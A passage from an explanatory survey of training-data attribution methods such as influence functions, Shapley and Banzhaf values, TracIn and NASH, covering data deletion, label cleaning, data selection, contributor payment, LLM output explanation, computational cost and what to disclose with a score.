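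The PBRF and the further-training standard of Wei and colleagues are unsuitable here because both continue from the finished model, which could still use what it learned from the deleted data, as it does with B.

Since only one group matters, a request needs one retrained model, or a few to average out the noise. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that unlearning methods that guarantee the model has forgotten the data could sometimes replace retraining. Unlearning is less dependable in large language models. Matlin and colleagues cite one study in which suppressed behaviour came back when the model learned unrelated facts, and another in which unlearning damaged neighbouring knowledge. An unlearned model's behaviour is therefore a poor measure of group influence.

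A company with thousands of deletion requests might settle for summed influence-function scores. Experiments by Koh and colleagues showed that these scores can help identify which deletions will hurt the model most, but not how much they will hurt it.

The main objection is that the person making the request may not care about influence at all. If only A1's owner asks, the retrained model is identical to the old one. Her claim to have the record removed is just as strong, and the model still learns what the record contained from A2 and A3. Group influence therefore can't show her whether the deletion worked, though the company can use it to predict how a deletion will affect the model. That prediction also goes out of date as other people's requests remove the remaining copies.

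### Finding bad labels

An engineer cleaning a dataset wants a short list of examples for someone to check. The usual score for choosing them is self-influence, an example's influence on its own loss, which tends to be high when the label is wrong.

Suppose someone has entered A1's desired output as 4 by mistake. After training on all four examples, the model predicts 2 for A1, a loss of 2. Without A1 it would predict 1, a loss of 4.5, so A1's self-influence is 2.5. The other two copies score 0.625 each and B scores 0.5, so the mistake ranks first. Garima and colleagues' experiment on real images from CIFAR-10 showed that a TracIn version of this ranking finds most of the wrong labels early.

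Once the engineer corrects A1, all three copies score 0 and B, still at 0.5, moves to the top of the list. B's label is right, but B is the only example of its kind, and high self-influence can mean either a wrong label or a rare example. The ImageNet images that Feldman and Zhang found to be memorised were also more useful than average. The list should therefore go to a person rather than an automatic filter.

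Errors are harder to catch when they share the same wrong label. If all three copies have the wrong output of 4, deleting any one of them changes nothing, so all three have a self-influence of zero. An annotator who misread the instructions could produce thousands of errors like this. To find them, the engineer needs a query with a trusted label. For a query with input (1, 0) and correct output 1, training on the three bad copies raises the loss from 0.5 to 4.5. With v as minus the loss, the Shapley value assigns each copy a third of the change in v, or −4/3, while leave-one-out influence is still zero. A Shapley-style score on trusted queries is therefore better for finding systematic mistakes, while self-influence suits scattered ones.

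### Selecting training data

Someone who can keep only m training examples wants the set of m that trains the best model. The usual shortcut is to score every example and keep the m with the highest scores. Data Shapley seems well suited to this because it averages each example's contribution over many combinations of the other examples.

The running example shows how the shortcut can fail. Suppose the desired output is 3 for the copies of A and 0.9 for B, and a higher prediction is better. The Shapley value is 1 for each copy and 0.9 for B, so the copies rank first, whereas leave-one-out and Banzhaf rank B first. If we keep one example, the Shapley ranking is the right one to use, because keeping a copy gives a prediction of 3 and keeping B gives 0.9. If we keep two, we would keep two copies under the Shapley ranking, and the prediction would still be 3. Under the other two rankings, we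 would keep B and one copy, and the prediction would be 3.9.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* proves that the problem is general. It considers any rule that uses only the Shapley values to decide which of two subsets trains the better model. The rule's worst-case rate of correct answers when the first subset is better, plus its worst-case rate when the second is better, is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. This is because very different utility functions v can have the same Shapley values. The paper gives an example with three data owners and a test set drawn equally from three sources.

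| | Owner 1 has | Owner 2 has | Owner 3 has | Accuracy with 1 and 2 | Accuracy with 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | source A | source B | source C | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Second case | A and B | A and B | C | 2/3 | 1 |

Every owner's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases, so the scores can't be used to tell that owners 1 and 3 make the better pair in the second case. Leave-one-out influence distinguishes these two cases, since it is zero for owners 1 and 2 in the second. But the theorem also extends to leave-one-out and Banzhaf, because they fail to distinguish other pairs of cases.

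The worst case covers every conceivable v, including many that no learning algorithm would produce. The same paper also proves that selection by Shapley value is optimal if the data divides into good and bad examples, swapping a bad example for a good one never lowers performance, and we keep exactly as many examples as there are good ones.

Its experiments with logistic regression fit this account. On clean data, the sets with the highest Shapley values did about as well as the average random set, sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse. When many labels were wrong, they came close to or beat the best of 50,000 random sets. The poor results on clean data are especially informative because the test used the same validation data as the scores, which should have favoured the Shapley value. Data Shapley therefore works well for removing bad data but is unreliable for choosing among good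 data.

*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* accepts that taking the highest scores can fail, and changes the selection rule. A single score for overall accuracy hides which queries an example helps with, and adding up scores ignores overlap between examples. The proposed method, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for every validation query. It then builds the set one example at a time, each time choosing the example that most increases

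sum over queries of −exp(−λ × total score of the chosen examples for that query),

where λ is a setting. This sum rises steeply for queries that the chosen examples don't yet support and levels off for those they do.

For the running example, we can treat (1, 0) and (0, 1) as separate queries and set λ to 1. We first choose a copy of A because it adds 0.63, while B would add 0.59. A second copy of A would then add only 0.23, so we choose B next. These choices give the best set at both sizes.

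In the paper's experiments, on small tabular datasets and on BERT and Llama-2-7B, NASH beat random choice and ordinary Data Shapley at every selection size. It needs no extra training runs, because accuracy is an average over queries and the results for each query already exist. Once the scores were ready, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 examples took under a minute. The same method also improved selection with other semivalues. Those that give more weight to small subsets could do better when only a few examples were kept.

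NASH's success supports using Shapley values for single queries together with a rule for overlap, but it gives little support to the idea that one number can describe an example's worth for selection. Hammoudeh and Lowd similarly contrast influence methods with coresets, which are small sets chosen to stand in for the full data. A coreset needs only one of the three copies of A, whereas most influence methods give similar examples similar scores.

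### Paying contributors

The Shapley value is appealing for royalties because its scores add up to the total, so they divide a fixed pool exactly. Leave-one-out influence would be a bad basis for payment even if everyone were honest, because two hospitals with equivalent records could each get nothing.

But payment changes behaviour, since contributors who know the rule can copy their data or split it between accounts. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) work through a case with three data owners in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. One owner's data adds 3 units of performance by itself, an average of 2 alongside one other owner's data, and 1 alongside both. She then opens a second account with an exact copy of her data, which adds nothing to the original. The upper half of the table gives her combined payment from both accounts, using the paper's formulas.

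The lower half shows a case of splitting from *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*. Two owners' datasets are worth 1 together and 0 separately. One owner divides her dataset among several accounts, so that the model needs every part.

| What the owner does | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Two accounts, same data in each | 0 | 2.33 | 2 |
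| Three accounts, same data in each | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| One account, whole dataset | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two accounts, half the data in each | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Three accounts, a third in each | 3 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

Under the Shapley value, she gains by either copying her data or splitting it in two. As she adds copies, her payment approaches 3, the value of her data on its own, and the increase comes out of the other owners' shares. Under leave-one-out influence, copying reduces her payment to zero, but splitting doubles it.

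Under the Banzhaf value, she never gains by splitting her data, but the scores don't add up to the pool, and rescaling them so that they do restores the incentive to split. After she splits her data in two, the three accounts have equal Banzhaf values, so each gets a third of the pool and she collects 0.67, as she does under the Shapley value. Any rule that distributes the whole pool and gives interchangeable accounts equal shares will have the same result.

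*Quotient Semivalues* proves that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value exactly and remove every incentive to use false names. The theorem assumes that accounts are free. In the splitting case, a second account earns the owner an extra 1/6 and a third adds another 1/12, so a fee of more than 1/6 per extra account would make splitting unprofitable.

Experiments on less tidy data show similar incentives. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019), one party holds images of the digits 0 and 8, and another holds 2 and 8. As the second party added copies of its dataset under new names, its total Shapley value across all its names rose and the honest party's fell. The proposed remedy keeps the Shapley formula but replaces accuracy with a different value function v. With this change, the two parties' payments were equal however many copies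 there were.

*Quotient Semivalues* instead groups similar examples before scoring them. In a simulated market with eight providers, copying examples and spreading them over several accounts raised a provider's Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest amount. Grouping reduced this to 0.96, but it did nothing against a provider who split distinct examples among three accounts, because no two of those examples resembled each other. That provider still received 1.61 times the honest amount, and preventing this required knowing who owned the accounts. The right similarity threshold also depended on the data. Strict thresholds worked for photographs but missed near copies of news text, and on the simulated data a loose threshold merged unrelated providers and made splitting more profitable. Lee and colleagues' proposed method for shell companies addresses the division of a fixed dataset, so the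 two defences could work together.

Contributors can also manipulate what they teach the model. Gao and colleagues studied ten participants who jointly train an image classifier. Each trains on its own images and sends only the resulting parameter changes to a server, which scores the participants with a version of the Shapley value. In the attack, the lowest-scoring participant adds a small batch of synthetic images, labelled with classes missing from its own data. It tunes these images so that their gradients point in the direction the shared model is already moving.

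Across nine combinations of dataset and network, this participant rose from tenth place to between second and seventh. A standard defence that discards unusual updates was worse than random guessing at catching it. In a test with leave-one-out scores, credit also shifted towards the manipulator.

In Gao and colleagues' results, the attack lowered accuracy in six of the nine combinations, by up to 4.4 percentage points, and raised it in the other three, by up to 7.1, although they describe it as leaving accuracy intact. Where accuracy rose, the participant may have earned some of its new credit, since synthetic images that fill a gap are a real contribution. But a payment scheme should not reward a participant for raising its score while the model gets worse, as happened in the other six combinations.

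The Shapley value is therefore the natural choice for payment, provided that the players are verified suppliers and not accounts. A market that can't check identities would pay suppliers partly for how many accounts they hold.

### Explaining a language model's output

When someone asks which training documents led to a chatbot's answer, researchers use gradient scores because retraining a large language model without each candidate document in turn would take too much compute.

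*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), an early large-scale study, used the EK-FAC approximation on models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the larger models, the most influential passages tended to share ideas with the output, while for smaller ones they more often shared only words. Influence fell to almost nothing when the researchers reversed the order of key phrases in a passage. They checked their approximation on smaller networks against the PBRF rather than against retraining, so their scores don't establish what the model would have produced if the passage had been left out of its training data.

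Computing a gradient for every document in a pretraining corpus was too slow, so researchers shortlisted passages by word overlap, among other shortcuts. This risks discarding passages that share ideas with the output but few words. Schoenegger and Roth recommend that any faster method used for shortlisting come from the same family as the final method. For influence functions, that would mean a simpler gradient score.

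Attribution for large language models is becoming easier to compute, with software libraries such as Bergson and *dattri-LLM* (2026) now offering it. The accuracy of the scores is a bigger obstacle. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies, the latest from 2026, in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering language models' training data. It also describes a method by Rosser and colleagues (2026) that edits influential training examples to change a model's behaviour. The changes were reliable only in image models, and with transformers and language models they faded as training went on.

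MAGIC shows that accurate scores are possible for fine-tuning, but it requires too much computation per query to explain everyday outputs of a model that took months to pretrain.

Accurate influence scores might still not give the person asking what they need. Matlin and colleagues distinguish data that shaped an output from sources that support it. They cite fact-tracing work by Chang and colleagues (2025), in which influential examples often contributed to an answer through general associations between names and relations, without stating the fact. A model might name a country as someone's birthplace because it was trained on many texts linking similar surnames to that country. Those texts did influence the answer, but a reader who wants to verify the birthplace needs a search engine to find a source that states it.

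It is sensible to use gradient scores to shortlist documents, then test the shortlist by removing those documents together and retraining. For pretraining data, the test will usually have to use a smaller model. The results of Grosse and colleagues are a reason for caution, because if large and small models are influenced by different passages, removing a document that mattered to the large model can have little effect on the small one.

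### What the methods cost

Retraining methods do most of their computation before the first query, while gradient methods repeat much of theirs for each new query. The table builds on Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison, with n as the number of training examples.

| Method | Models to train | Gradients to compute | What to store | For a new query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1, times any repeats | none | all the models | run the stored models on it |
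| Random subsets (Feldman and Zhang, Banzhaf) | often thousands | none | all the models | run the stored models on it |
| Exact Shapley value | 2ⁿ | none | all the models | run the stored models on it |
| Influence function | 1 | n, plus an inverse-Hessian calculation | the final model | repeat the calculation |
| TracIn with checkpoints | 1 | n at each checkpoint | the checkpoints | repeat the calculation |
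| HyDRA | 1 | n at each step it tracks | a vector the size of the model for each example | multiply the stored vectors by the query's gradient |
| MAGIC | 1 | a backward pass through the whole run | some intermediate states | another backward pass |
| In-Run Data Shapley | 1 | almost none beyond training | the scores | train again |

The "gradients" column excludes the gradients needed to train the model. With 50,000 examples and six checkpoints, TracIn computes 300,000 gradients for training examples. HyDRA avoids repeating such work, but its stored vectors would fill about 200 gigabytes for a model with a million parameters. An influence function can also reuse its training gradients if there is room to store them, so researchers often compress them.

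The number of queries can therefore determine which method is practical. A hospital that wants to explain thousands of predictions from a small model could train a few thousand models on random subsets of the data once and reuse them for every prediction. For a single prediction from a large model, an influence function takes far less computation. In-Run Data Shapley suits a developer who chooses the queries before training starts, but it can't be used to investigate a complaint that arrives after training.

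### What to disclose with a score

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports a claim they have already decided to make, even after other methods have failed to support it. They consider this risk smaller now that their results show how incomplete a picture any one family of methods can give. Knowing this helps readers only if they also know which other methods the person tried.

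In the running example, suppose A1's owner and the developer disagree about how much A1 contributed to the prediction of 2. The owner can cite the one-pass TracIn score of 1 and claim half of the prediction. The developer can cite A1's leave-one-out influence of 0, or use influence functions to argue that none of the four examples had any effect. All these numbers are exact, so checking the arithmetic would not reveal that either side had picked the definition that suited it. An honest analyst makes the same kind of selection by trying several methods and stopping at the first plausible ranking.

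A report of influence scores should therefore give enough detail for someone else to compute the same quantity:

- the measured behaviour, the query and the sign convention;
- the comparison, such as deleting one example, deleting a group or averaging over subsets, and whether the players are examples or suppliers;
- whether the scores describe one trained model or an average over runs, with the number of runs and the variation between them;
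- the estimator and any settings that affect the result, such as the damping, the checkpoints or the rule for very small subsets;
- every method the analyst tried, including those that gave a different answer, and whether the choice came before or after seeing the scores.

The report should also claim no more than its evidence supports. Matlin and colleagues treat attribution scores with a stated target and comparison as evidence about which data contributed. In their account, the scores don't establish that the same data will be useful in later training, or that a pattern noticed in the top-ranked documents explains the behaviour. To claim that changing the data would help, they say, a developer has to change it and measure the result.

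An adequate report on A1 could be short: "Retraining from zero weights without A1 leaves the prediction for (1, 1) at 2. Retraining without A1, A2 and A3 lowers it to 1. The Shapley values are 1/3 for each copy and 1 for B." The owner and the developer could still disagree about payment, but neither could hide the number the other relies on. When the model and its data are private, outsiders can't repeat the calculation, so someone independent would need access to both to check it.
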